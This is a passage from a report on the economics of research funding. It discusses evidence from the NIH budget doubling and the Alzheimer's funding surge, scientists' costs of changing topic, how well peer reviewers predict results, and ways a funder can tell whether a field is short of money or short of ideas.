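Nearly all of this evidence is about papers and patents, and money can increase the number of papers without making them more useful. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes*, linked 8,715 NSF grants for research on education to 84,519 publications by their recipients. To avoid comparing winners with losers, they compared scholars who had received their first grant with others who would receive one later. After a grant, scholars published more, but their papers were not cited more on average and did not appear in more prominent journals. In many cases both citations and journal prominence fell, especially in recent decades.

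José Miguel Benavente and colleagues compared proposals near the cut-off for grants from Chile's national research fund and found that the grants led to more papers but not better ones.

The extra papers may still have been useful even though the average fell. A scholar who goes from four papers a year with 20 citations each to five with 18 each has a lower average, but total citations rise from 80 to 90. Many education projects are also meant to help teachers, who rarely write papers that cite them. The timing of a first grant isn't random, since scholars may apply when they have a lot of new work ready to publish. Still, the result fits Nelson's view of education as a field with many trials that don't build on one another. Gao and colleagues also measured how far each proposal departed from earlier NSF projects, and found that the more novel ones did not consistently lead to more papers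 or citations.

Paper counts overstate progress most when a programme has stalled. If the foundation from the start of this report doubled the battery programme's budget, its laboratories could make and measure twice as many variations on known compounds and publish the results. With an elasticity of 0.4, they would publish 32% more papers. An economist would correctly report a positive effect of funding, but the chance of finding the new material would rise by less than half a percentage point. To detect progress, the economist would have to measure something closer to the goal, such as the energy that the best new material stores per kilogram. None of the four main studies does this. They cover whole universities or hundreds of research areas, most of which were working well.

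The harm from a cut also doesn't show how much an equal increase would help. In the p × e model, halving the battery programme's budget lowers its chance of success by 1.1 percentage points, while raising the budget by half adds only 0.3, because its researchers have already tried most of what they know how to try. For the vaccine programme, the loss would be 7.6 points and the gain 6.8. So evidence from cuts is a reasonable guide to the effect of an increase when a programme is short of money, but it can badly mislead a funder when the programme is short of ideas.

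Cuts also do damage that the model leaves out. After the funding drops that Babina and colleagues studied, the affected laboratories shrank, and the researchers became about 30% less likely to work at a university. If a funder restores the money two years later, the people who knew how to run the experiments may have left.

Babina and colleagues found 27 programmes in which federal money suddenly rose by at least 40%. Researchers in those programmes published more papers and filed fewer patents, roughly the reverse of what happened after the cuts, though with so few cases the estimates are imprecise. These increases were also temporary, so they gave scientists little reason to change subject or train for a new career. A lasting increase would give them that reason, and would give universities time to hire people and build laboratories.

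## Whether people and ideas keep pace with a surge: the NIH doubling and Alzheimer's research

Congress can double a research budget in a few years, but training a biologist takes ten years or more, and new ideas can't be produced on a schedule. A field's absorptive capacity is how much new money it can spend before returns fall sharply. Two surges in American medical research funding tested this capacity. Congress doubled the budget of the whole NIH from 1998 to 2003, and from the mid-2010s it multiplied funding for research on Alzheimer's disease, where decades of work had produced no drug that slowed patients' decline.

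### The NIH doubling

The Senate voted 98–0 in 1997 to endorse doubling the NIH's budget in five years, as Gomez Diaz, Ghaffarzadegan and Larson (2012) recount in *Unintended Effects of Changes in NIH Appropriations*. Annual spending rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Adjusted for the rising cost of biomedical research, the increase was 66%, according to Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*. The budget then rose by only 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, and hardly changed in the next two years, while costs kept climbing. By 2007 the NIH could buy about 11% less research than at its peak.

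Freeman and Van Reenen wrote in a shorter essay, *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008), that this fall largely undid the increase. But by their own figures, the NIH had lost about a quarter of what it gained, because a budget that grows by 66% and then shrinks by 11% is still 48% larger than at the start. Even so, laboratories were cutting staff, and Robert Weinberg, a leading cancer biologist, wrote that the engine of American biomedical research was "being taken apart, piece by piece".

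Freeman and Van Reenen explain how a field can be in crisis with far more money than it had ten years earlier. They borrow the accelerator model, which economists use to explain why business investment swings more than sales do. In their version:

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) · K(t−1)

Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists and loses 5% of them a year, so it needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. If a funder wants 1,500 scientists within five years, the field has to grow by 100 a year as well as replace those who leave. That takes 150 newcomers in the first year and 170 in the fifth, but only 75 a year from the sixth. More than half the openings for new scientists disappear, although the field is 50% larger than before and nobody has cut its budget. If the same growth took 20 years, the yearly intake would peak at 99 before settling at 75.

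Fast growth also has adjustment costs, the losses a field suffers when people, laboratories or topics have to change quickly. Setting up five laboratories at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as setting up one. If disruption rises with the square of each year's growth, a common assumption in such models, the five-year expansion causes four times as much disruption in total as the 20-year one. Freeman and Van Reenen therefore recommend slow, steady increases. But in the example, the 20-year path provides 3,750 fewer years of scientists' work over those two decades. A funder with an urgent goal might reasonably accept the disruption, provided it plans for the year when growth stops.

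### Where the money went

*Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) compares NIH grants during the doubling with the average for 1995 to 1998. In 2003 the NIH made 47% more awards, and the average grant was 23% larger after inflation. Applications rose by 43%, so the success rate stayed at about 30%. At this stage scientists seemed able to absorb the money, at least in that they wrote enough proposals for it.

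The trouble came afterwards. The table uses Freeman and Van Reenen's figures for standard NIH research grants.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from previously funded scientists | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Awards to them | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |
| Applications from possible first-time winners | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Awards to them | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
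| Success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |

Applications from experienced scientists grew more in the three years after the doubling than in the five years of the doubling. If applications had stayed at their 2003 level, the success rate for both groups together would have fallen from 30% to about 25% by 2006. It fell to 21%, so the extra applications account for roughly 40% of the drop.

Freeman and Van Reenen emphasise that anxious scientists each sent in more proposals to improve their odds, but their tables suggest that growth in the number of applicants mattered more. Among experienced scientists, the number of applicants rose by 17% between 2003 and 2006, while applications per person rose by only 4%. Some of these applicants were trying again after a rejection the year before, but many others had built up laboratories during the boom and now needed grants to run them. Gomez Diaz and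 colleagues describe how universities had put up research buildings with their own money, expecting NIH grants to repay it, and then pressed their staff to win those grants. This competition left scientists less time for research. Robert Siliciano, who studies infectious disease at Johns Hopkins, told senators in 2007 that he now spent 60% of his time on applications, up from about 30%, though he was asking for more money and so had reason to choose a striking figure.

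A surge can also go into higher pay. Salaries make up most research spending, and the number of trained scientists changes little in the short run, so employers with new money bid against each other for the same people. In "Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?" (1998), Austan Goolsbee compared scientists' pay with federal research spending from the late 1960s to the mid-1990s. Pay rose significantly when spending did, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers employed on defence projects. Goolsbee concluded that estimates which ignore this may overstate the effect of government research money by 30% to 50%. Companies without government contracts also had to match the higher salaries, so they could afford less research.

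Higher pay probably took up a smaller share of the NIH doubling. The budget rose by 76% after consumer inflation and by 66% after inflation in research costs, so research costs rose only about 6% relative to consumer prices over five years. Research costs usually rise faster than consumer prices anyway. The relative rise in costs was small partly because American laboratories could recruit abroad. They hired many more postdocs (researchers with doctorates on temporary contracts), and much of the increase came from people born outside the United States, about half of whom had also trained elsewhere.

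These recruits had poor prospects of a permanent job. About three-quarters of postdocs in the 1970s went on to academic posts, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20% to 30% of the larger group in the 2000s to do so. The imbalance between postdocs and posts existed before the doubling. The age at which scientists won their first major grant was also already rising, and went from 35 in 1970 to nearly 43 in 2005. The NIH did little with its new money to change either trend.

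Hur and colleagues compared biomedical postdocs in national surveys from 1995, 2001 and 2003. After the budget increase, postdocs stayed longer in their temporary jobs but published no more papers on average, which Hur and colleagues treat as a sign that the money did not make postdocs more productive. The money may still have increased their total output, because the number of postdocs in the biological sciences grew by 18% during the doubling. If each published as much as before, their total output also grew by 18%. With a 66% increase in funding, that would be an elasticity of about 0.33, well within the range found in studies of smaller funding changes.

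### Did the doubling produce more science?

The best-known evidence that the doubling failed comes from Frederick Sachs, a physiologist at the University at Buffalo. In *Is the NIH budget saturated?* (2007), he counted papers in a large index of journals, using keywords such as "biology", "neuron" and "DNA", and compared American laboratories with those in countries that had not doubled their budgets. Output grew in both groups. Sachs saw no jump in the American figures, and they did not fall when the NIH's budget flattened.

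With an elasticity of 0.4, a 66% increase in real funding raises output by about 22%, spread over several years and only in the laboratories that the NIH supports. Sachs was therefore expecting too much when he looked for a jump in proportion to the money. In his data, annual growth in American papers with the keyword "neuron" rose slightly, from 2.9% between 1996 and 1999 to 3.6% between 1999 and 2005, which put the number of papers in 2005 about 4% above the earlier trend.

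But neither the 4% nor the missing jump is reliable. The index grew from 4,500 journals to 6,500 between 1994 and 2006, or about 3% a year, which may explain a large part of the growth in papers. A keyword such as "biology" also picks up plant science and ecology, which the NIH hardly funds. The foreign comparison mixes countries with very different trends. China's "neuron" papers were growing by about 40% a year, which could hide an American acceleration in any comparison of national totals.

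Sachs rejected the idea that the results were still to come, arguing that the delay would have to be longer than ten years. But the surge began in 1999 and his counts stop at about 2005. A graduate student who joined a laboratory in 2002 might publish an important result in 2008, and a drug based on it might reach patients in 2020. By 2008 the freeze had already begun to shrink the same laboratories, so even perfect counts from later years would combine the effects of the surge and the freeze.

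There was no good comparison group within the United States either, because the NIH dominated American biomedicine so completely that no similar set of laboratories went without the extra money. Freeman and Van Reenen concede that they cannot rule out that the doubling led to more and better science. Gomez Diaz and colleagues built a computer simulation in which a sudden funding increase eventually harms research, but they tuned it to match the history of the doubling, so it shows only that their explanation could have produced those events. There is much stronger evidence for the surge's effects on careers and applications than for its effect on discovery.

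Little of this evidence bears directly on whether a field lacks ideas, because Congress spread the new money across nearly all of biomedicine and the NIH's reviewers chose among whatever scientists proposed. Alzheimer's research is a harder test because Congress directed new money at one goal after most attempts to reach it had failed.

### Eight times as much money for Alzheimer's research

Most Alzheimer's researchers since the early 1990s have worked from the idea that the disease starts when fragments of a protein called amyloid clump into plaques in the brain. A second protein, tau, then forms tangles inside nerve cells, and the cells die. Good evidence for the first step comes from families in which people develop Alzheimer's in their forties or fifties because of inherited mutations that affect how the body makes amyloid. But removing amyloid from people who are already ill may come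 too late, and in older patients other causes may matter as much.

Between 2002 and 2012, researchers tested 244 compounds against Alzheimer's in clinical trials. Only one won approval, a drug that eases symptoms without slowing the disease. In 2012 the US government nevertheless set a goal of preventing and effectively treating Alzheimer's by 2025. The NIH was then spending around $500 million a year on Alzheimer's research. From 2016 Congress added several hundred million dollars almost every year, and annual funding reached about $3.9 billion. The later figure also covers related dementias, so the true increase was somewhat less than eightfold, but still proportionally far larger than the NIH doubling. The whole budget of the National Institute on Aging, which manages most of the money, tripled in five years, as Bernard (2020) notes in *UPDATE ON NIH INCLUSION ACROSS THE LIFESPAN*.

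The institute had to find researchers to spend the money. It accepted Alzheimer's proposals with worse review scores than it required for other research on ageing. The NIH also offered researchers with grants on other subjects, such as cancer or diabetes, extra money for a year if they added an Alzheimer's question to their project. Newcomers arrived, including young scientists and established ones from other specialities, but it is harder to tell how much their research changed. An immunologist who moves from studying inflammation in the gut to studying it in the brain may bring a new approach, while a biologist who adds one Alzheimer's experiment to an existing project may have changed little except the project's label. The NIH counts both projects toward Alzheimer's research.

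The field's topics did broaden. Geneticists had linked about 20 regions of the genome to the disease by 2013 and 75 by 2022, and many of the genes involved are active in microglia, the brain's immune cells. These findings gave researchers a reason to study the immune system, whatever they thought of amyloid. By 2025 companies and universities were testing 138 drugs for Alzheimer's, of which only about a fifth targeted amyloid. Others targeted tau, inflammation, metabolism or the signals between nerve cells.

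The surge probably doesn't account for all of this variety. One amyloid drug after another failed in large trials between 2012 and 2019, and those failures would have pushed drug companies toward other targets whatever the NIH budget. International teams funded by several governments also did much of the genetic work.

### The antibodies

Antibodies that clear amyloid from the brain finally slowed the disease. US regulators gave full approval to lecanemab in 2023 and approved donanemab in 2024. They had also approved aducanumab in 2021, against the advice of their expert panel, but its maker withdrew it three years later.

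In lecanemab's main trial, 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's received the drug or a placebo for 18 months. Doctors rated their memory and daily functioning on an 18-point scale. Patients on the placebo got worse by 1.66 points and those on lecanemab by 1.21, so the drug slowed the decline by 27%. If people decline at a steady rate, patients on lecanemab were about where those on the placebo had been five months earlier. Donanemab slowed decline on the same scale by 29%, a difference of 0.7 points. Many doctors doubt that patients or families would notice differences this small. Both drugs also cause swelling in the brain, which scans found in about 13% of patients on lecanemab and 24% of those on donanemab. The swelling usually causes no symptoms, but a few patients have died.

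These results make it hard to say whether Alzheimer's research had been short of ideas. Part of the long stall was due to poor execution of the amyloid idea. Several earlier antibodies removed little plaque, and some trials enrolled many people who had no amyloid in their brains, because doctors chose them by their symptoms. Once companies had stronger antibodies and could select patients with brain scans, targeting amyloid worked a little. In the p × e model, p was fairly high for slowing the disease slightly. But removing nearly all the plaque brought only a small benefit, which suggests that p is low for stopping the disease by targeting amyloid alone, at least in people who already have symptoms.

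Critics can call the surge a failed earmark. The NIH spent more than $25 billion on Alzheimer's and related dementias in the decade to 2025, and the government missed its 2025 goal. Companies developed the approved antibodies from an idea dating to the early 1990s and paid for the main trials. Among the best-known alternatives, a drug meant to stimulate microglia failed in 2024, and semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug, failed in two trials with about 3,800 people in 2025. By the end of 2025, US regulators had approved no drug that slows Alzheimer's by acting on anything other than amyloid.

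Supporters can describe the same decade as the start of a slow success. A new drug often takes 10 to 15 years to go from laboratory finding to approval, so an approach that the NIH first funded in 2016 could easily still be in trials in 2026. Some benefits came sooner. In 2025 US regulators cleared the first blood test to help diagnose Alzheimer's by detecting signs of amyloid in the brain. NIH-funded laboratories contributed a great deal to the years of work behind it. Such tests can replace many costly scans and make it cheaper to find patients for trials, including trials of drugs that don't target amyloid. Failed trials can also be useful, because researchers can stop arguing about an idea once it has been properly tested and failed.

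The antibodies provide little evidence about the surge, whichever account is right. Lecanemab's second round of trials began in 2012, four years before the large increases, so the new money can't have produced the idea. The small size of the benefit also isn't evidence against research that the new money started later. A fairer test will be how well drugs aimed at other targets perform by the early 2030s, and whether the best of them came from people or projects that the surge brought in.

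### The price of moving a scientist

Whether a surge brings in new approaches depends on how readily scientists change what they work on. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, measured this in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) using the NIH's requests for applications, which invite proposals on a set topic and reserve money for them. He compared the wording of each request with the abstracts of scientists' earlier papers to see how close the topic was to their usual work. He then looked at who applied, allowing for the size of the award and the expected competition.

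Scientists' closeness to a topic affected whether they applied much more than the size of the award did, though larger awards did attract more applicants. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic had about 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile.

Myers also estimated how much it would cost to get a scientist to change topic by one standard deviation, which is a modest shift. ACSH, an American science advocacy group, gives the example of a vaccine researcher who switches to a different virus but keeps the same animal and methods. According to the abstract of Myers's working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), that shift takes four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The figure is rough.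 ACSH reports the same $1 million but describes it as an award about 65% larger than normal, and the abstract of the published version describes the amount only as substantial.

If it takes about $1 million a year to get a scientist to switch from one virus to another, the extra $3.4 billion a year for Alzheimer's would be enough for about 3,400 scientists to make a switch of that size. Moving from cancer to brain disease, or from amyloid chemistry to immunology, is a much bigger change. Scientists still spend the money on research, so it isn't necessarily wasted. Myers found that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the grants' extra cost. But ACSH reports that many winners went back to their old interests when the grant ended, and that winners published more papers but not better ones.

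The requests for applications that Myers studied were one-off competitions, typically for grants of about four years, whereas Congress raised the Alzheimer's budget year after year. This gave scientists more reason to retrain for a field that looked likely to stay well funded. Myers's estimate of how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics slightly may therefore be too high for a lasting increase. That advantage would disappear if Congress froze the Alzheimer's budget, as it froze the NIH budget after 2003.

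### The pivot penalty

Scientists who move to new topics tend to produce less influential work. Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues measured this in "The pivot penalty in research" (2025), using about 26 million papers and a large set of US patents. They scored each paper by comparing the journals it cites with those the same scientist had cited before, from 0 (the same journals in the same proportions) to 1 (entirely different journals). Of the papers closest to a scientist's earlier work, 7.4% were among the most-cited 5% for their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it.

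Scientists might change subject because their work is already going badly, which would produce the same pattern. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at events that pushed or pulled scientists into new topics, such as the retraction of papers they had relied on and the arrival of Covid-19. They found the penalty in those cases too, and it has grown over the past five decades.

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) found a similar penalty among American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China and changed topics as relations between the countries worsened. Changing topics was associated with fewer citations, but the scientists who stayed closest to their old topics lost more funding. A scientist can therefore have good reason to move to a topic that is easier to fund, even when the new work will have less influence.

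*Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) recommends that anyone who wants to promote a specific topic fund people who already work on it. That is sensible advice for a field short of money, but less so for a field short of ideas, where those people have spent years on the approaches that failed. The citation figures also can't distinguish a much-cited refinement of an old approach from a paper that opens a new one. Going by the two percentages, an insider is 3.4 times as likely as a distant outsider to write a highly cited paper. A funder who wants a new approach should still prefer the outsider if an outsider's highly cited paper is more than 3.4 times as likely as an insider's to open one. Nobody has measured how insiders' and outsiders' highly cited papers compare in this respect, for Alzheimer's or any other stalled field.

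Changing fields may be less of a setback early in a career. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) followed people who applied to doctoral programmes outside the discipline they had trained in. Universities were less willing to admit them, and those who enrolled were less likely to graduate. But they published as many early papers as other students, and these were cited as often. The applicants who got in despite the handicap may have been unusually good, so this does not prove that changing fields early is harmless. Still, the findings suggest that doctoral places are a cheaper way to bring new approaches into a field than large grants for established scientists, if the funder can wait for the students to finish and has jobs for them afterwards.

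### Whether targeted grants change what people study

Evidence from outside the United States also suggests that targeting money has a limited effect. *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* (2026), from the Research on Research Institute, compared grants for set topics with open grants in Norway and Switzerland. It found no clear evidence that the targeted grants led to larger or more sudden changes of topic. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant did concentrate on its subject. But across everything the grant-holders published before, during and after the grant, their interests drifted gradually, about as much as those of scientists with open grants. A funder who looked only at papers acknowledging its grants would therefore greatly overestimate how much it had changed the field.

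*Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) found something similar in European Union and NIH health programmes. The descriptions of funded projects changed more than the resulting publications did, so scientists seem to adapt their proposals faster than their research.

Energy research is at least a partial exception. Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, compared American scientists who won clean-energy grants with similar scientists who did not. After the grant, the winners' work moved closer to the grant's topic. The shift was largest for ARPA-E, a US agency that funds risky energy technology and seeks out people from other fields, and smaller for general calls from the NSF. RoRI compared one kind of grant with another, whereas Popp and colleagues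 compared winners with people who had no such grant. RoRI also combined many programmes with different aims, which could hide a few that worked as well as ARPA-E.

Popp and colleagues show that the newcomers' topics changed, but not that the newcomers solved anything. Still, a funder could act on the difference between ARPA-E and the general calls by reserving part of its budget for people who have never published on the problem, and judging them on whether their approach is new to it. The terms of the grant matter too. For *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical scientists, and many who had changed course said they could do so only because their funding was flexible. One compared some funders to trains, which can only go where the track leads, and others to jeeps. Congress gave Alzheimer's researchers a goal and a deadline, but a scientist looking for an alternative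 to amyloid also needed funding that allowed a change of direction.

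## Whether a funder can tell in advance

Congress committed billions of dollars a year to Alzheimer's research before anyone knew whether the field had enough new ideas to spend the money on. A more cautious funder could start with the general signs drawn from growth diagnostics, then try the more specific tests in this table.

| Test | Result if money is short | Result if ideas are short | How it can mislead |
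|---|---|---|---|
| Read the best rejected proposals | Several would clearly advance the goal | They repeat known routes | Applicants write what they think reviewers want |
| Ask researchers what they would do with ten times the money | They name specific experiments and prices | They want more of the same, or can't say | Everybody has a use for money, and people hide their best ideas |
| Ask experts separately about the next steps and their cost | Their answers are similar | Their answers differ widely | A whole field can agree on a wrong route |
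| Look at well-funded groups on the same problem | They are well ahead | They are stuck too | They may have done the work badly |
| See what newcomers to the field work on | They join established routes | They try new ones | They may follow old routes to get jobs, or just relabel old work |
| Offer a prize | Entrants propose known methods, or can't afford to enter | Outsiders send in new approaches | Nobody may have the idea yet |
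| Pay for a small pilot | The measure that matters improves | It doesn't improve, though the work was done well | The pilot may be too small or too short |

### Rejected proposals and wish lists

The NIH has a programme for unusually risky and ambitious projects, which funds 8 to 12 of the 150 to 300 proposals it receives each year. *Our 'Second Chance' Program for NIH Transformative Research Applicants* (Youngs, 2017) describes how the NIH told everyone it had turned down in 2016 that they could send their proposals to Open Philanthropy, a large US funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy received 120 proposals in three weeks and funded four of them for a total of $10.8 million.

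The funder's staff had expected bolder ideas and found many of the proposals a bit conventional. Youngs suspects that applicants had held back to get past the review panels. If so, they may well have had bolder ideas than the ones they proposed. At least one project seemed to be limited mainly by money. The largest grant, $6.4 million, went to researchers who had a preventive cancer vaccine and wanted to test it in 800 pet dogs. The staff were sure that they had passed over some deserving projects, though they disagreed about which.

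Average review scores can also hide new ideas. Agencies usually rank proposals by average score, and Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point out that reviewers are less likely to all praise a novel idea. On the NIH's scale, where 1 is best, a proposal with scores of 1, 1 and 7 averages 3 and ranks below one with three 2s. A funder looking for missing ideas should ask for the individual scores and read the proposals that split the panel.

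Researchers may be franker when a funder asks what they would do with ten times the money. Most laboratories could spend twice the money by hiring more people, but to spend ten times as much they would have to think about what to do after the obvious experiments. The vaccine researchers from the start of this report could name eight untested candidates and price each trial. The battery researchers might ask for robots that make compounds faster. The funder should then ask which compounds they would make and why, because if they can't say, they probably lack a theory.

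A funder can learn little from a scientist's enthusiasm, since most recipients of Fast Grants said they would change their research if their money came without restrictions. A vague answer doesn't prove that ideas are missing either, because a scientist with a good idea may want to keep it from rivals. *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2007) cites a study in which only 14% of experimental biologists were willing to discuss their current research openly with colleagues.

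### Whether experts agree

In 1980, estimates of the cost of making liquid fuel from coal ranged from $24 to $80 a barrel. Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, took this range as a rough sign of how uncertain the cost was. A funder can get the same kind of evidence by asking a dozen experts what the next few steps are and what they would cost, as long as the experts answer before they talk to each other.

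Agreement among experts is harder to interpret. The planners of the Human Genome Project estimated its cost well, but they were scaling up a method that laboratories already used every day. The American fusion plan of 1976 was badly wrong, and at that time nobody had run a fusion machine in conditions close to those of a power plant. So a funder should also ask the experts what their estimates are based on.

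### Rich laboratories, newcomers and prizes

If well-funded groups are stuck on the same problem, giving more money to other groups looks unpromising. But well-funded groups sometimes fail partly through poor execution, as drug companies did in the early trials of amyloid antibodies. Before ruling out an approach, a funder has to check that these groups tested it properly.

Lakhani and colleagues studied 166 problems from 26 companies in fields such as drugs and chemicals. Most of the companies had first tried and failed to solve them in their own well-funded laboratories, some for several years. The companies then posted the problems on InnoCentive, a website where over 80,000 scientists could compete for prizes averaging about $30,000. Outsiders solved 49 of the problems, or 29.5%.

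In one case, neither a company's researchers nor the leading toxicologists they consulted could explain an odd result in a drug safety study. A protein crystallographer solved the problem within weeks using methods common in her field. Winners who answered a survey had spent an average of 74 hours on their solutions, and nearly three-quarters had built on existing solutions. For these 49 problems, the companies evidently had enough money but lacked an idea that somebody elsewhere already had or could quickly work out.

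The other 117 problems are harder to interpret. Perhaps nobody had the idea, the prize was too small, or the work cost too much for people who would be paid only if they won. More than half of the problems required an experimentally tested solution, so researchers who are short of money may not enter even when they know what to do. A funder could make the results easier to interpret by offering one prize for a written plan and a separate grant to test it.

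Prizes seem to work best when they reach people far from the problem. Scientists were more likely to win if they thought the problem lay outside their own field. *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, a later study of 166 such challenges, found that both social and technical outsiders did well. But the survey reached only about 40 winners, and outsiders probably entered only when they thought they had an answer, so the result doesn't mean that a randomly chosen outsider would do better than an insider. The companies knew what a solution had to do, which made entries fairly easy to judge. Judging is harder in fields such as AI alignment, where funders have also offered prizes.

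Newcomers' choices are free to observe but less informative. Some newcomers bring new methods and others just relabel existing work, as in Alzheimer's research. A funder could tell them apart by ignoring their grant titles and comparing the methods in their new papers with those in their own and the field's earlier papers.

### How well reviewers predict results

Several of these tests rely on experts to judge which research will succeed. Li and Agha's study of NIH grants is the best-known evidence that they can. It compared grants that the same panel had scored in the same year. Grants that scored about 10 percentile points worse had roughly 20% fewer citations. Part of that gap could reflect applicants' reputations, so Li and Agha controlled for the applicants' earlier papers and grants, career stage and university. The gap was still 15%, which suggests that reviewers learned most of what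 they knew from the proposals rather than the applicants' CVs.

The scores were better at predicting the biggest successes. Grants with the very best scores produced about twice as many papers among the most-cited 0.1% as those scoring around the 10th percentile. Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, considers this only modest skill, since highly accurate reviewers might have picked out grants ten times as likely to produce such a paper. Jeremy Berg, who has studied NIH success rates, told Science News that there was "a lot of scatter at every score" (*A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*).

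Fang and colleagues found from the same data that scores were almost useless beyond the top two percentiles. The results may differ because the studies handled citations differently. The average grant earned 291 citations and the median grant 116, so a few highly cited grants can distort a comparison of raw totals. Li and Agha measured percentage differences, which reduces this problem. Clancy prefers their method but thinks both studies show that the scores contain limited information.

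In New Zealand, reviewers did worse. In *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output*, Gush, Jaffe and colleagues (2015) followed the teams behind 1,263 proposals made from 2003 to 2008 to the Marsden Fund, the country's main source of money for basic research. They compared the publications and citations of both funded and rejected teams before and after they applied, allowing for the effect of the funding. Teams that the panels ranked higher did no better afterwards, and in the main analysis the lowest-ranked teams produced 20% to 30% more than the highest-ranked ones, after adjusting for past output. That gap was smaller under another statistical method, and for publications it could have been due to chance. Gush and colleagues suggest that panels may give too much weight to a team's past success.

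They also think the Marsden panels had a harder job than the NIH's. The NIH has about 200 specialised panels, while one Marsden panel covered all of physical sciences and engineering, so its members often had to compare very different kinds of research.

Neither study provides much evidence about weak proposals. Li and Agha looked only at funded grants, because winning the money probably makes researchers more productive, which would distort a comparison with rejected applicants. About 99% of the grants in their data scored in the better half. The Marsden study includes rejected teams, but they had all passed an earlier round in which panels rejected 71% to 84% of applications based on a one-page summary. Reviewers may be good at spotting bad proposals even if they rank good ones poorly, but these studies would not show that.

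Leaving out the low-scoring proposals weakens the correlation between scores and later results. Suppose that scores and results have a correlation of 0.5 across all proposals, and that both follow a bell curve. If a researcher can see only the top-scoring 20%, the correlation falls to about 0.26. The scores then explain 7% of the variation in results instead of 25%, even though the reviewers are just as skilled.

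In 2009 an economic stimulus law allowed the NIH to spend $1.7 billion on projects it would normally have turned down, which gave researchers a rare chance to see how such projects turn out. Clancy describes a study by Park, Lee and Kim that compared them with normally funded projects. The normally funded projects produced 13% more publications and had a 7% chance of producing one of the most-cited papers, compared with 4% for the stimulus projects. So reviewers could partly tell the two groups apart, but many of the proposals that would normally have been turned down were still worth funding.

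How well a funder can predict results also depends on who reviews the proposals. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) examined 16,636 evaluations of proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder. It used a language model to measure how close each proposal was to the evaluator's own publications. Only scores from evaluators who had worked on closely related subjects predicted later publications and citations. Evaluators with papers in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on funding decisions but were no better at predicting results.

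The close experts were fairly accurate when they disliked a proposal but much too optimistic when they liked one. A funder should therefore take their doubts seriously and discount their praise, although expert doubts can be wrong, as when the panel told Mario Capecchi to drop his gene-targeting project. All these studies measure success mainly by papers and citations, which a stalled programme can produce in large numbers.

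### Recognising who knows the answer

John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, raised a deeper objection in "What Money Cannot Buy" (2020). A funder who doesn't understand a subject can't tell real experts from people who only sound like experts. Hiring an adviser doesn't solve this, because the funder would have to recognise a good one. In a follow-up later that year, "When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth", Wentworth writes that there is probably some way to cure cancer in five years with a billion dollars, but that even if somebody knew how, Jeff Bezos could not pick that person out from the thousands who wrongly claim to know.

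If Wentworth is right, a programme can stall even though one person has the missing idea and another has the money to carry it out. The funder's tests have the same problem, because somebody has to judge which rejected proposals are good, which experts to consult and whether a newcomer's method is really new. Wentworth recommends that people learn the subject themselves. A foundation could at least give a programme officer a year to study a field before making large grants in it.

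Often, though, a funder can check an answer without being able to find it. The company with the puzzling drug study posted the problem and judged the solutions, so it did not need to know in advance that a crystallographer was the right person to ask. This works when checking is much easier than solving, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify or a material whose strength anyone can measure.

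Checking is much harder when the goal is decades away, because the funder has to rely on an earlier sign of progress, and choosing that sign takes knowledge too. For example, a scan can easily show whether a drug has cleared amyloid from the brain, but clearing it has helped patients only a little.

A funder can also back several rival routes at once. Suppose ten researchers propose different routes, only one of which works, and the funder can't tell which. Backing one gives a 10% chance of success, and backing five gives 50% for five times the money. With thousands of candidates, as in Wentworth's example, five grants would hardly help, so the funder also needs a cheap way to shorten the list. The routes must be different enough to fail for different reasons. Five antibodies against amyloid are closer to one route than to five, because they would all fail if amyloid were the wrong target.

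A foundation that doesn't understand a subject could still use software like Franzoni and colleagues' to find reviewers who have worked on it. This is only a partial answer, because in a stalled field the closest experts may be the people whose own approaches have failed, and they may all share the assumption that is holding the field back.

### Paying for a pilot

A funder who can't judge a route by reading about it may be able to pay for a small test. Suppose a research programme would cost 100 and yield 250 if its route is sound, and nothing if it isn't. The amounts could be in millions of dollars. The funder thinks there is a 30% chance that the route is sound. Committing the full amount gives an expected result of:

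0.3 × 250 − 100 = −25

If the funder can only fund the whole programme or none of it, it should turn the programme down. But suppose it could first fund a pilot that costs 5 and would pass 90% of sound routes and 20% of unsound ones, and the full programme would still cost 100 afterwards.

1. The chance that the route is sound and passes is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.
2. The chance that it is unsound and passes anyway is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.
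3. The chance of a pass is therefore 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41.
4. After a pass, the chance that the route is sound is 0.27 ÷ 0.41, or about 66%. The programme breaks even at 40%, so the funder goes ahead.
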